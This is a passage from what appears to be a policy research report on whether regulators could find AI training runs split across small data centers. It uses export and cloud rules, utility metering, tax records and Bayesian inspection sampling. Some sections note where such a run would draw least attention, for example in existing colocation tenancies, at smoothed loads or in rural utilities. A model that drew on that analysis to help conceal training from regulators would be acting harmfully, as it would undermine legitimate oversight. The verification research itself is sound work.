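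In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for cloud services, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover domestic customers because it grew out of a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services.

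A provider would have had to report if it had "knowledge" of such training. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), knowledge included awareness that such training was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from willful blindness. So a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look at its own records. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would make compliance much easier, but a customer hiding a training run could sign a false certification.

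The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule regulates infrastructure as a service, which normally means renting computing from whoever owns the machines. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include services that deliver web content or look up internet addresses. Even so, a landlord whose tenants bring their own servers would probably fall outside the rule, while a cloud company renting space from that landlord would be covered. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

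Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, also required cloud providers to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast networking. This requirement took effect, but the order was revoked in January 2025. Its threshold would have been far too high to catch dispersed training anyway, since a site with 3,600 H100s reaches 3.6×10^18 operations per second, less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

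The Cloud Security Act, a lighter approach that two members of the US House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors want to give companies legal clarity when they report a customer. The bill could help a provider that already has suspicions, but it would not require anyone to look for split workloads.

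### The export rule of November 2026

The strongest current rule comes from export control. Until 2026, the US government did not count selling access to computing power as an export, a position it set out in 2009 and confirmed in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data center in a third country could therefore let a Chinese company remotely use chips that nobody could legally ship to China. This use was not necessarily illegal, even if the operator noticed it.

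An interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments, changed this on November 19, 2026. Exporters and others who transfer advanced chips now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

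The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so an H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. About 750 H100s, which would need roughly 1 MW, reach the limit. The 5 MW site in the sizing example has almost five times the limit's total processing performance.

Dividing the chips among smaller sites may not avoid the limit, which also applies to the total across "linked data centers", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. The sites of a synchronous training run plausibly qualify, but it is less clear whether sites that exchange a small update every 20 minutes do. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

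The rule is less clear about colocation landlords, because the duty falls on those who export or transfer the chips, and a landlord normally does neither. Later changes in use can also require a license, which gives the chips' owner, who in a colocation facility is the tenant, a reason to keep track of who uses them. Data centers that were already providing this much computing to the restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk future export restrictions. The applications could give officials a partial list of existing arrangements, but it would probably omit those the parties want to hide.

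The same rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Shipments to qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt, but the exporter has to report them. These records would help investigators trace chips to a recipient without relying on a landlord to notice them. A broader draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

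| Measure | Does it cover colocation landlords? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Yes, from 500 kW | In force, with much tenant data missing |
| US customer-identification rule | Probably not | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalized |
| Executive Order 14110 | Aimed at cloud providers and developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US remote-access export rule | Unclear | In force since November 19, 2026 |
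| Cloud Security Act | Aimed at cloud providers | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Detection of split workloads | No, designed for cloud providers | Research proposal |

None of the US measures in the table would clearly require a landlord to report an American developer that trains on its own chips in rented space.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the landlord's interests

Tenants have legitimate reasons to keep their computing private. DIGITALEUROPE warns that competitors could use the number of racks at a site to infer a company's hardware and services, and that electricity and traffic figures could help attackers choose a target. These are good arguments against publishing the records, but they also imply that an official could learn a lot from a rack count and an electricity bill without reading any of the tenant's data.

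Confidential reporting to an authority would address much of this concern. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted authorities to delete the records within two years, which would limit later investigations. For example, records of a training run in early 2025 would have been deleted by May 2028.

Power and equipment records can support a rough estimate of how much computing a tenant has done. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use) and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. The 10^26-operation run in the sizing example takes about 69 million H100-hours. One 5 MW site contributes 8.6 million of those hours over 100 days, so it would trigger a warning set at 10% of the threshold on day 80 but would not reach one set at 25% in that time.

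A landlord could make a similar estimate from a tenant's electricity meter. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 8.6 million H100-hours correspond to about 12,000 MWh. The landlord would need to know which chips the tenant has, since newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. The estimate would also be an upper limit on training, because the chips might have spent the time answering users' requests. But it would show which tenants could have contributed substantially to a large run.

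Cost is a weaker objection to this kind of record than to the broader proposals, because operators already meter power for billing and log visitors for security. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required much more, including audits and government approval of each provider's identification program. Asking landlords to verify tenants' software would be harder still, as the EU's experience with server data suggests.

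The operator's own interests may be the larger obstacle. A tenant that reserves 4 MW for its computers at $150 per kilowatt a month pays $7.2 million a year, and an operator that asks unwelcome questions could lose that tenant to a competitor. Liability, which Malaysia's government threatened to impose on landlords of illegal crypto mines, can give operators a reason to ask anyway. But a landlord can only report what it has reason to find suspicious, and a tenant that runs AI servers at a steady load and pays its bills is the kind of customer many operators now want.

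## Northern Virginia and other hubs: a few megawatts among gigawatts

Many colocation landlords have their buildings in a few hubs, the largest being northern Virginia, outside Washington, DC. A 5 MW tenant there is about 0.1% of the market's load, so regional totals would never reveal it. However, the hub has almost no free space and few large electricity customers, and its main utility has kept detailed meter records on data centers since 2013.

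### The largest data center market in the world

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, counted about 150 data center sites with 340 buildings in the state. The smallest sites needed about 1 MW, and some campuses needed 200 MW or more. Utilities had forecast a combined peak of about 5,050 MW for 2024, an average of about 34 MW per site or 15 MW per building. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties in northern Virginia have 80% of the state's industry, and Loudoun alone has about half.

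Dominion, the main utility, has connected 450 data centers, which account for more than a quarter of its Virginia sales, according to Utility Dive. The count is higher than JLARC's 340 buildings, probably because of new construction and a different way of counting. Stan Blackwell, who directs Dominion's data center practice, counts only 54 companies as data center customers, and reports in *Data Center Forecasting* (2025) that seven of them make up 72% of demand.

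These customers' billing demand, the peak figure Dominion uses to calculate charges, rose from 462 MW in 2013 to 3,584 MW in 2024, and Dominion forecast 4,149 MW for 2025. At the pace forecast for 2025, demand grows by 40 MW, enough for the eight sites in the sizing example, in less than a month, and by 400 MW, enough for an 80-site run, in about eight months.

The latest figures are higher. Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) reports that Loudoun's main cluster of data centers has reached a maximum of 4,248 MW and Prince William's 2,186 MW, though not at the same moment. These maxima probably include data centers that buy power from local cooperatives instead of Dominion. The real estate firm CBRE counted 4,040 MW in the rental market at the end of 2025 (*Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025*, 2026). By mid-2026 the rental market had 4,497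 MW, of which only 10.8 MW was available, and developers had another 2,420 MW under construction (*North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply*, 2026).

Contracted capacity is far larger than any of these numbers. DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*, reports that Dominion had 54.9 GW of data center capacity at various stages of contracting in late October 2026. Just over 12 GW of that was under electric service agreements, the final contracts customers sign before Dominion connects them.

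### From the transmission line to the rack

High-voltage lines bring power to a substation, which often serves only data centers. Dominion Energy calls such a connection a delivery point and publishes its plans for new ones. Its *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026) includes, for example, a 230-kilovolt delivery point for a data center customer in Stafford County. According to Virginia Business, Dominion receives about ten requests a month, typically totaling 2,000 to 3,000 MW, or an average of 200 to 300 MW each.

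Transformers at the substation lower the voltage, and cables carry the power to the buildings. Dominion installs a billing meter only after the customer signs an electric service agreement that states the contracted capacity, according to a letter from Blackwell (2026) to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states.

Behind that meter, the landlord's own equipment divides the supply among halls, tenants and racks. Batteries protect the computers from brief power failures. In a centralized design, each battery system typically supports 2 to 5 MW, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, so a 5 MW tenant would use one to three. Other designs put 3 to 4 kW units in the racks.

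An investigator could therefore place a fast meter at the substation, at the building, or inside the building on a hall or battery system. The utility controls the first two places, and the landlord controls the rest.

### Dilution at each metering point

The tenant's share of the measured load rises steeply along this path:

| What the meter covers | Load | Share of a 5 MW tenant |
|---|---|---|
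| The whole market, in round numbers | 5,000 MW | 0.1% |
| A substation for data centers | 300 MW | 1.7% |
| A large recent building | 72 MW | 7% |
| The average Virginia site in 2024 | 34 MW | 15% |
| The average Virginia building in 2024 | 15 MW | 34% |
| A hall of 8 MW | 8 MW | 63% |
| The battery systems that serve the tenant | 5 MW | 100% |

The lowest share that Kimpson and colleagues tried in their simulated meter test was 20%, and the tenant's share at the substation is about a twelfth of that. For a 5 MW tenant to reach 20%, the meter can cover at most 25 MW. The average Virginia building is small enough, but many new ones are not. CBRE (2026) lists the sale of a 72 MW building in Gainesville, Virginia, and a deal for three others that total 288 MW. In buildings of that size, the meter would have to be inside, on a hall or a battery system, and the investigator would need the landlord's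 cooperation. Covering the whole market in blocks of at most 25 MW would take at least 200 fast meters.

Nobody has tried the test below 20%, so it might still work there. If the other tenants' loads fluctuate independently, the strength of their combined fluctuations in the spectrum grows in proportion to their total load. That load is 20 MW at a 25 MW meter and 295 MW at a 300 MW substation, or about 15 times as much. The line tracker raises an alarm only when a rhythm is about 2.5 times as strong as the median fluctuation. A rhythm at the substation would therefore have to be about 37 times as strong as the median at the smaller meter to be detected.

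Other AI tenants are a more serious obstacle. A 100 MW training cluster on the same substation would produce power swings 20 times as large as the 5 MW tenant's, so the tracker would probably follow the larger cluster and miss the smaller one. An alarm would then show only that someone on the substation was training a model, which is to be expected in northern Virginia.

The daily load pattern helps even less. Blackwell puts the load factor of Dominion's data center industry at about 90%, so a flat load is normal there. Adding up many customers smooths the total, but the loads of individual data centers are probably fairly flat too.

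How quickly a customer fills its connection is more informative. In July 2025, Dominion had 9.8 GW of capacity under electric service agreements, more than twice the demand it forecast for that year. According to Blackwell, colocation companies generally take five to seven years to reach their planned load, cloud companies three to five, and crypto miners about one. A tenant that goes from nothing to a steady 5 MW within weeks would therefore be unusual. The landlord would see the jump on the tenant's own circuits, but Dominion would see only a step in the building's total load.

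That clue may become less useful because landlords increasingly charge tenants for a minimum of 60% to 85% of their reserved power, whether or not they use it, according to CBRE. This gives tenants a reason to reserve less power and use it sooner.

### What operators learned when data centers left the grid

On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load suddenly dropped off the grid in northern Virginia. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centers at 60, an average loss of 25 MW each. According to NERC, grid operators had not anticipated an event like this.

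The incident began when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches at both ends tried to restore the line, causing six voltage drops in 82 seconds. Each drop lasted less than a tenth of a second, which the data centers' batteries could easily cover. But many data centers also count disturbances, and typically, if three occur within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

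The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of this load. Investigators had to ask the data centers' owners why it had dropped off the grid, and the owners explained the counting scheme. NERC then advised grid companies to require models of how large customers respond to disturbances, and to watch for load losses during faults.

Dominion had been metering its data center customers for over a decade, so the event is poor evidence that the utility could not see individual sites. Operators did not know what equipment was behind the meters, and they would have the same difficulty with a training run. The meter shows that a building draws 5 MW, but somebody has to ask the owner what the computers are doing, and a dishonest owner could lie.

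The problem recurred even though it was known. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected in February 2025. On July 22, 2026, another 230-kilovolt line failed and the grid lost about 3,800 MW of load, in the largest such event PJM has experienced. The first data centers to disconnect caused the voltage to rise, and the high voltage caused a second group to disconnect.

Within about two weeks of the 2026 event, Dominion had a timeline accurate to the second and had traced the losses to the Loudoun and Prince William clusters. It also found that one data center had fed power back into the fault, as Wharton reports. Engineers can therefore single out one site when it does something extreme. A 5 MW site that disconnected and reconnected with the others would have been 0.13% of the lost load and would not have attracted attention.

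New reliability rules will probably not change that for small sites. The draft that Wharton presented would require owners to register only computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The owner of a large colocation building might have to register it, but the draft does not mention tenants.

A grid fault could occasionally help investigators link dispersed sites. If a fault stopped one site in a synchronous training run, the others would stop too, even in states where the grid was working normally. But batteries normally keep the chips running through a fault, so this might work only if a site's owners had saved money on backup power.

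### Scarce space and well-documented customers

Anyone hiding a training run in northern Virginia would first have to find data center capacity there. The 10.8 MW available in mid-2026 would hold two 5 MW tenants, if it is not scattered in smaller pieces. The eight-site run needs almost four times that capacity, and the 80-site run needs 37 times as much.

A new site typically takes four to seven years from requesting a delivery point to getting a meter, according to Utility Dive. The customer has to control the land, submit an engineered site plan and pay a $250,000 deposit before Dominion begins an engineering study of 9 to 12 months. To continue, the customer must agree to cover Dominion's costs if it cancels. These steps, which Blackwell describes for data center customers in general, produce many documents.

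An owner who planned ahead would have an easier time. Tenants' occupied space grew by a net 468 MW in the first half of 2026, so 40 MW leased in advance would have been less than a tenth of that growth. A company that already rents space would be harder to find than a newcomer, because it could replace its ordinary servers with AI chips and use the power it already has. The work would not seem strange, since landlords now often convert older halls for AI equipment, according to CBRE.

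Dominion has only 54 data center customers, so an authority could question all of them in less time than it would take to inspect 450 buildings. The 47 customers outside the top seven average about 25 MW each, so a list of their tenants above 1 MW would be short. CBRE reports that landlords are becoming more selective about tenants' finances because so many tenants now depend on AI, so a newly formed company with no credit history would have to answer more questions than a known one.

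Dominion keeps detailed records, but Blackwell explains that when it forecasts demand, it models its seven largest or fastest-growing customers separately and treats the other 45 or so as a single group. An odd change at a small customer could go unnoticed in that group even though the meter had recorded it. However, Blackwell recommends that utilities monitor the effects of AI training and inference separately, which suggests that utilities have commercial reasons to tell the two apart.

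State tax law also creates records of which sites are data centers. Since July 1, 2026, operators have owed $0.011 per kilowatt-hour used at each data center, under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Utilities must list the tax separately on the bill, according to the National Law Review (2026), so they have to know which customers are data centers. A site drawing 5 MW all year would owe about $480,000. An owner who passed off a data center as a warehouse would therefore be evading tax, and the state would have a financial reason to look for such cases, as Malaysia's utility does for stolen power. The tax applies to facilities whose primary services are storing, managing and processing data, so a cluster inside a working factory might be exempt. The law expires on July 1, 2028.

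Virginia exempts data centers and their tenants from sales tax on computers, and about 90% of the industry uses the exemption, according to JLARC. Companies reported $33.2 billion of exempt equipment for fiscal year 2025 (Uptime Institute, 2026). A tenant who wanted to avoid the exemption's paperwork would have to pay sales tax on a very expensive purchase.

The public also watches the region's data centers closely. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, and some residents complain about constant low-frequency noise. In August 2026, state regulators ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to data centers (DiGangi 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). But residents and regulators are mostly concerned with new buildings, noise and electricity prices, and a tenant who moves into an existing hall has little effect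 on any of these.

The hub may also offer less cover than one would expect from its gigawatts of demand. Eight training sites, if each had its own building, would be about one in 57 of the data centers connected to Dominion, compared with one in 250 in the middle estimate for the whole United States. Tenants are better hidden, because a colocation building often has 20 or more of them. But most of those tenants must be small, since 20 tenants using 5 MW each would need 100 MW.

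### Slough, a smaller hub

Britain's closest equivalent is Slough, a town just west of London. Its data centers used 1.3 TWh from the grid in 2024, an average of about 150 MW, according to Shah. That was 65% of the town's grid electricity use, a far larger share than in Virginia, although Dominion's data center customers together use about 25 times as much electricity as Slough's data centers.

A 5 MW training site would add 3.4% to the average draw of Slough's data centers, or 2.2% to that of the whole town. Both figures are far below the meter test's 20% threshold, so investigators would need to measure individual buildings or halls there too. Published statistics would not expose the site either, because it would use 12,000 MWh over 100 days and Shah gives local consumption to the nearest 100,000 MWh.

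A large run would be harder to hide in Slough. Its data centers' electricity consumption doubled between 2020 and 2024, adding about 20 MW of average draw each year. The eight sites in the sizing example would together use as much power as two years of that growth added, and 80 sites would use more than two and a half times as much as all the town's data centers did in 2024.

Neighboring Hillingdon, a London borough, may be a better place to add a training site unnoticed. Data center consumption there grew fivefold over the same four years, to 0.5 TWh. Most of the increase came from data centers that were already operating in 2020, whereas new buildings were a major cause of the growth in Slough. Where existing data centers regularly increase their load, another 5 MW in one of them looks normal.

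The British method has an advantage in both places because it links meters to individual data centers. Statisticians can therefore examine a building's consumption even when they can learn nothing from the town's total. However, a single meter for a shared building does not separate the tenants' consumption.

### An isolated site in a rural county

A 5 MW site far from any hub makes up a much larger share of the local load. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, according to JLARC, so a rural county of 20,000 might use 20 MW. A new 5 MW site would then account for 20% of the county's 25 MW total. If one substation served the whole county, the site's share of the load on a single fast meter there would reach the share tested in simulation, and nobody would need to enter the building. But the rest of the load would come from homes, farms and shops, and nobody has tested the detector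 against those.

There would also be few similar customers nearby. The earlier estimates for Britain and the United States imply 27 to 91 sites of 1 to 20 MW for every million people. A county of 20,000 people would have at most about two, perhaps a sawmill and a food plant, and an official could check them in an afternoon.

Outside a hub, fewer people are likely to ask what a building is for. A small utility has no department for data centers and may never have served one, so its engineers might accept a plausible story. Published figures may also be less detailed than in a hub. Shah, for example, combines South West England with Wales to protect the confidentiality of the few data centers there.

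Many rural utilities are customer-owned cooperatives, and JLARC warns that a large unpaid data center bill could bankrupt one. A cooperative might therefore ask a new 5 MW customer for financial information that would help identify the customer's owner.

Data centers are also becoming less unusual in the countryside. By September 2024, seven Virginia localities with no data centers had approved campuses or had applications pending. JLARC notes that distance from users matters little for AI training, so rural areas can compete for it. But most of these projects are large campuses that go through public hearings, and a single 5 MW building would still be unusual in a county with no other data centers.

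An investigator with access to utility records can find an isolated site more easily than one in a hub. But a training run spread over eight rural counties might involve eight utilities, each with one unusual customer and no reason to share information with the others. If the same eight sites were in northern Virginia, Dominion alone might hold the records for all of them.

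## Combining the evidence: could investigators pick out the sites?

If one authority could collect the records of all those utilities and compare the sites with each other, its ability to pick out the training sites would depend mainly on how rare they are and how often ordinary sites look like them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a region has 5,000 facilities that draw 1 to 20 MW, and 20 of them belong to one dispersed training run.

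In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine a run split this way, with 5,000 H100s at each of 20 data centers. Each site would draw 7 MW at the sizing example's 1.4 kW per chip. In 100 days, the 20 sites together would perform about 3.5×10^26 operations.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Before investigators have any evidence, the odds that a given facility is a training site are 20 to 4,980, or 1 to 249. Bayes' rule gives the odds once they have some:

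odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To reach even odds that a site is used for training, investigators need evidence that is 249 times as probable at a training site as at an ordinary one. To be 90% sure, or have odds of 9 to 1, they need a ratio of about 2,240.

No single clue in the earlier sections comes close to identifying a training site. In the section on detection experiments, the simulated power meter test detected at least 96% of training traces and raised a false alarm on 1% of the others, a ratio of 96. With starting odds of 1 to 249, one alarm raises the odds to 96 to 249, a probability of 28%. In the section on rack power density, the use of mainly very dense racks had a ratio of about 30, which gives a probability of 11%.

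### Clues that overlap

Investigators can multiply the ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent. Among ordinary sites, those with one clue must be no more likely than the others to have the next, and the same must hold among training sites. A flat load and dense racks are not independent, because the busy AI halls that have one usually have the other.

Suppose 90% of training sites and 3% of ordinary sites mainly use dense racks, while 95% of training sites and 10% of ordinary sites have a flat load. Dense racks then multiply the odds that a site is used for training by 30, and a flat load multiplies them by 9.5. If the two clues are independent within each group, together they multiply the odds by 285. About 17 training sites and 15 ordinary sites would have both clues, so a site with both would have a 53% chance of being a training site. But suppose 70% of the ordinary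 sites with dense racks also have a flat load. Once investigators know about the racks, the flat load multiplies the odds by only 1.4. About 105 ordinary sites would then have both clues, along with the same 17 or so training sites, and the chance would be 14%.

The 70% is a guess, and investigators would have to measure the real figure at ordinary sites with dense racks. They would learn more from a clue from a different source, such as a shipping record or a report from a former employee.

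Overhead images would also be a fairly independent clue, but they work poorly for sites this small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signature. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI, which maps large US data centers, expects to miss some obscure ones, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

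### Screening every site with a power meter

If investigators put a fast meter at all 5,000 facilities and the simulated rates held, the test would flag about 19 of the 20 training sites. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 50 ordinary sites, so 28% of the flagged sites would be training sites. At 0.1%, it would flag about five ordinary sites, and 79% of the flagged sites would be training sites.

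The 1% rate applies to a single five-minute recording. A day contains 288 of them, so if the errors were independent, 94% of the ordinary sites, or about 4,700 buildings, would trigger at least one alarm on the first day. Investigators therefore need a rule that combines a whole day's recordings, such as the one Kimpson and colleagues designed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Their results from 2,000 simulated innocent days are consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.44%, or 2 to 22 false alarms in the example.

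Both rates are unknown at factories, mines and mixed data centers, so the next table adds a pessimistic false-alarm rate of 10%. It also repeats the calculation for the smaller and larger populations estimated in the sections on US data centers and on factories, assuming 20 training sites in every case. Each cell gives the number of false alarms, followed by the share of flagged sites that are actually training sites.

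| Ordinary facilities | Odds before screening | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890 (US data centers, low estimate) | 1 to 45 | 1 (96%) | 9 (68%) | 89 (18%) |
| 1,800 (all large customers in Great Britain) | 1 to 90 | 2 (91%) | 18 (52%) | 180 (10%) |
| 3,040 (US data centers, high estimate) | 1 to 152 | 3 (86%) | 30 (39%) | 304 (6%) |
| 4,980 (the example) | 1 to 249 | 5 (79%) | 50 (28%) | 498 (4%) |
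| 8,000 (all US facilities, low estimate) | 1 to 400 | 8 (71%) | 80 (19%) | 800 (2%) |
| 42,000 (all US facilities, high estimate) | 1 to 2,100 | 42 (31%) | 420 (4%) | 4,200 (0.5%) |

The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate here. If the test caught only half of the training sites in the example, investigators would still have ten real sites among 50 false ones. If it caught them all but had a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have 20 real sites among about 500 false ones.

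False alarms also differ in how much work they cause. Suppose 1,000 of the ordinary facilities are data centers with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the other 3,980 are factories and similar businesses with a rate of 5%. The test would flag one ordinary data center and about 200 factories and similar businesses. Investigators could use public records to clear most of the 200, but would have to look more closely at the data center.

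Longer recordings do not remove every false alarm, because some loads unrelated to AI training also have a persistent rhythm. If 2% of the ordinary facilities had such a load, about 100 sites would keep triggering false alarms no matter how long investigators watched.

Setting the alarm threshold is also difficult. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using recordings from periods when a site is known to be free of training, or artificial traces generated from the site's own data. Investigators searching for an unknown site have no such periods to rely on. They could instead rank all 5,000 facilities by score and visit as many as they can, starting from the top. They would not need an exact false-alarm rate, but the training sites would still have to score higher than most others.

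Metering 5,000 facilities for a day each with 50 portable meters would take 100 days, as long as the run itself. Shorter recordings would speed this up but miss more sites. In the simulations, the rule caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. A better way to save time would be to check the utilities' existing interval data first and skip facilities that clearly slow down at night or on weekends. If 70% do, the same 50 meters could cover the rest in 30 days. However, this screening could miss a cluster inside a factory that slows down at those times.

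### Visiting sites at random

Inspectors could also visit randomly chosen buildings instead of using meters. If they visit 500 of the 5,000 facilities, each training site has a 90% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all 20 sites is about 0.9^20, or 12%, so inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. They would find two on average, and almost certainly not all 20. About 170 visits would give a 50% chance of finding at least one, and about 700 would give a 95% chance.

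These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a training site. If they recognized only half of those they entered, the probability for 500 visits would fall from 88% to 64%.

Five hundred visits would be a lot by arms control standards. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that pace, 500 visits would take almost 28 years. A domestic regulator could work much faster. Malaysia's electricity utility, for example, found about 2,400 illegal crypto mines a year. But a regulator would still want to choose its targets.

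If inspectors can make only 18 visits, screening greatly improves their chance of finding a training site. Eighteen facilities chosen at random would have a 7% chance of including at least one. Eighteen chosen from the 69 that the meter test flags at a 1% false-alarm rate would have a chance above 99%. Even at a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance would be about half. A test can therefore be good enough for choosing which buildings to inspect even if it is far too weak to prove anything about a particular building.

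Inspections can also deter cheating without finding every site. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, borrows a model from cryptography in which a cheater wants above all to avoid getting caught. Deterrence then depends on the chance of detection multiplied by how much the cheater would lose if caught. An even chance of detection might deter an owner who stands to lose billions of dollars in chips. A government might cheat despite a higher chance of detection if it considers the AI model vital to its security.

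### What dispersal gives away

Splitting a run into more sites weakens the signal at each one, but it also gives investigators more chances to find one. If they visit 500 of 5,000 facilities at random, the probability of finding at least one site is 57% for a run with eight sites, 88% for 20 and over 99.9% for 80.

Suppose the screening test detects only 20% of the sites in the 20-site run, instead of 96%, because each site is so small or shares its meter with so many other loads. If the misses were independent, the test would still have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the 20. But investigators would have four real sites among 50 false ones, so only 7% of the flagged sites would be real.

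The misses probably would not be independent, because a single owner is likely to use the same equipment everywhere. If the owner's power supplies smooth the load enough to hide one site from the meter, they probably hide all 20. Random visits don't have this weakness, since the choice of building doesn't depend on what is inside it.

Splitting a training run across smaller sites can make it easier to find. In the British charging data, about 3,270 high-voltage customers are in a band that averages 1.1 MW, and about 6,530 are in one that averages 0.24 MW. A run that needs 40 MW would take 36 sites of the larger size, or about one in 90 of the customers in that band. It would take 167 of the smaller size, or about one in 40. The number of sites grows faster than the number of customers, so a random visit in the smaller band is more than twice as likely to find one. This comparison leaves out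 the many smaller businesses connected at low voltage, which would add some cover.

### Matching dips across sites

Investigators could also test whether several sites stop together. When a fault interrupts a synchronous run, every site has to stop, as the section on measured loads explains. The calculation below is an inference from that fact, and nobody appears to have tried it on real data.

At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a training run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day. Suppose five of those interruptions last long enough to lower a 15-minute meter reading noticeably, and suppose every ordinary facility also has five dips a day, at random times. A day has 96 readings, and there are about 61 million ways to place five dips among them. Two unrelated facilities would have about a 1 in 61 million chance of having dips in the same five readings.

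The 5,000 facilities form about 12.5 million pairs, of which only 190 are pairs of training sites. Investigators should expect about 0.2 false matches among all the pairs on the first day, so one day of matching would not be conclusive. After a second day of exact matches, coincidence would be practically impossible.

Real dips are less random than this, so investigators would have to ignore the moments when a large share of the region dips together. A cloud company's sites might also stop at the same time because of a faulty software update. Matching dips would then show that the sites share an owner or a program, but not necessarily that they are training AI.

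The matches would also be less exact, since a restart can span two readings and some sites recover faster than others. Low-communication training might produce no shared dips. Investigators would need to combine the interval data from every utility.

Researchers could run a cheap first trial with a developer that openly trains one model in several data centers. They could mix the interval data from those data centers with the records of a few thousand ordinary customers and see whether the method picks out the developer's sites.

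### From one site to the whole run

An inspector who enters one of the 20 sites will find about 5,000 AI chips at work, but this does not prove that the site belongs to a larger run. On its own, the site would perform about 1.7×10^25 operations in 100 days, well below a legal threshold of 10^26. The owner could claim to be training a modest model or adapting an existing one, which would be true of many companies with similar equipment. Rahman also doubts that a regulator could always prove a site's part in a dispersed run.

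Proof would have to come from links between sites. Payments might trace back to the same parent company, and network records might show regular exchanges with other addresses. Matching copies of the model could be the best evidence. In the basic form of low-communication training, all sites continue from the same averaged model, so copies saved just after an exchange should be identical. Developers who trained separately would not end up with billions of identical parameters.

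Inspectors might be able to check this without reading the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model fingerprint, a short code computed from the model that identifies it without revealing its contents. Inspectors could extend that idea by comparing fingerprints between suspected sites. With an ordinary hash function, changing one parameter produces a completely different code, so they would need copies of the model from the same moment. An owner could also alter the files, so a mismatch would prove little, although a match would be strong evidence.

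The comparison requires at least two sites, and 500 random visits would have only about a 61% chance of finding two or more. More often, inspectors would start with one site and follow its records to the rest. They would have to move quickly, because the first visit warns the owner. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites, partly because some newer training methods can continue after losing a site.

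### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Verification specialists disagree about how much effort to put into looking for buildings. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training. They group it with satellite images and customs data as a method a country can use without another's permission. They expect that investigators could roughly estimate a site's computing operations from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They add that dividing the chips among smaller sites weakens this whole class of methods.

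Others see power monitoring as one of several layers of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has sections on mechanisms that are inside chips, outside them or dependent on personnel, with appendices on analog sensors and whistleblower programs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests tamper-detecting power meters but notes that they cannot reveal what computation is running. In April 2026, Ansari rated power monitoring as ready for coarse detection but pointed out that no published study had measured its false-positive rate. Kimpson and colleagues published their simulated rates six months later.

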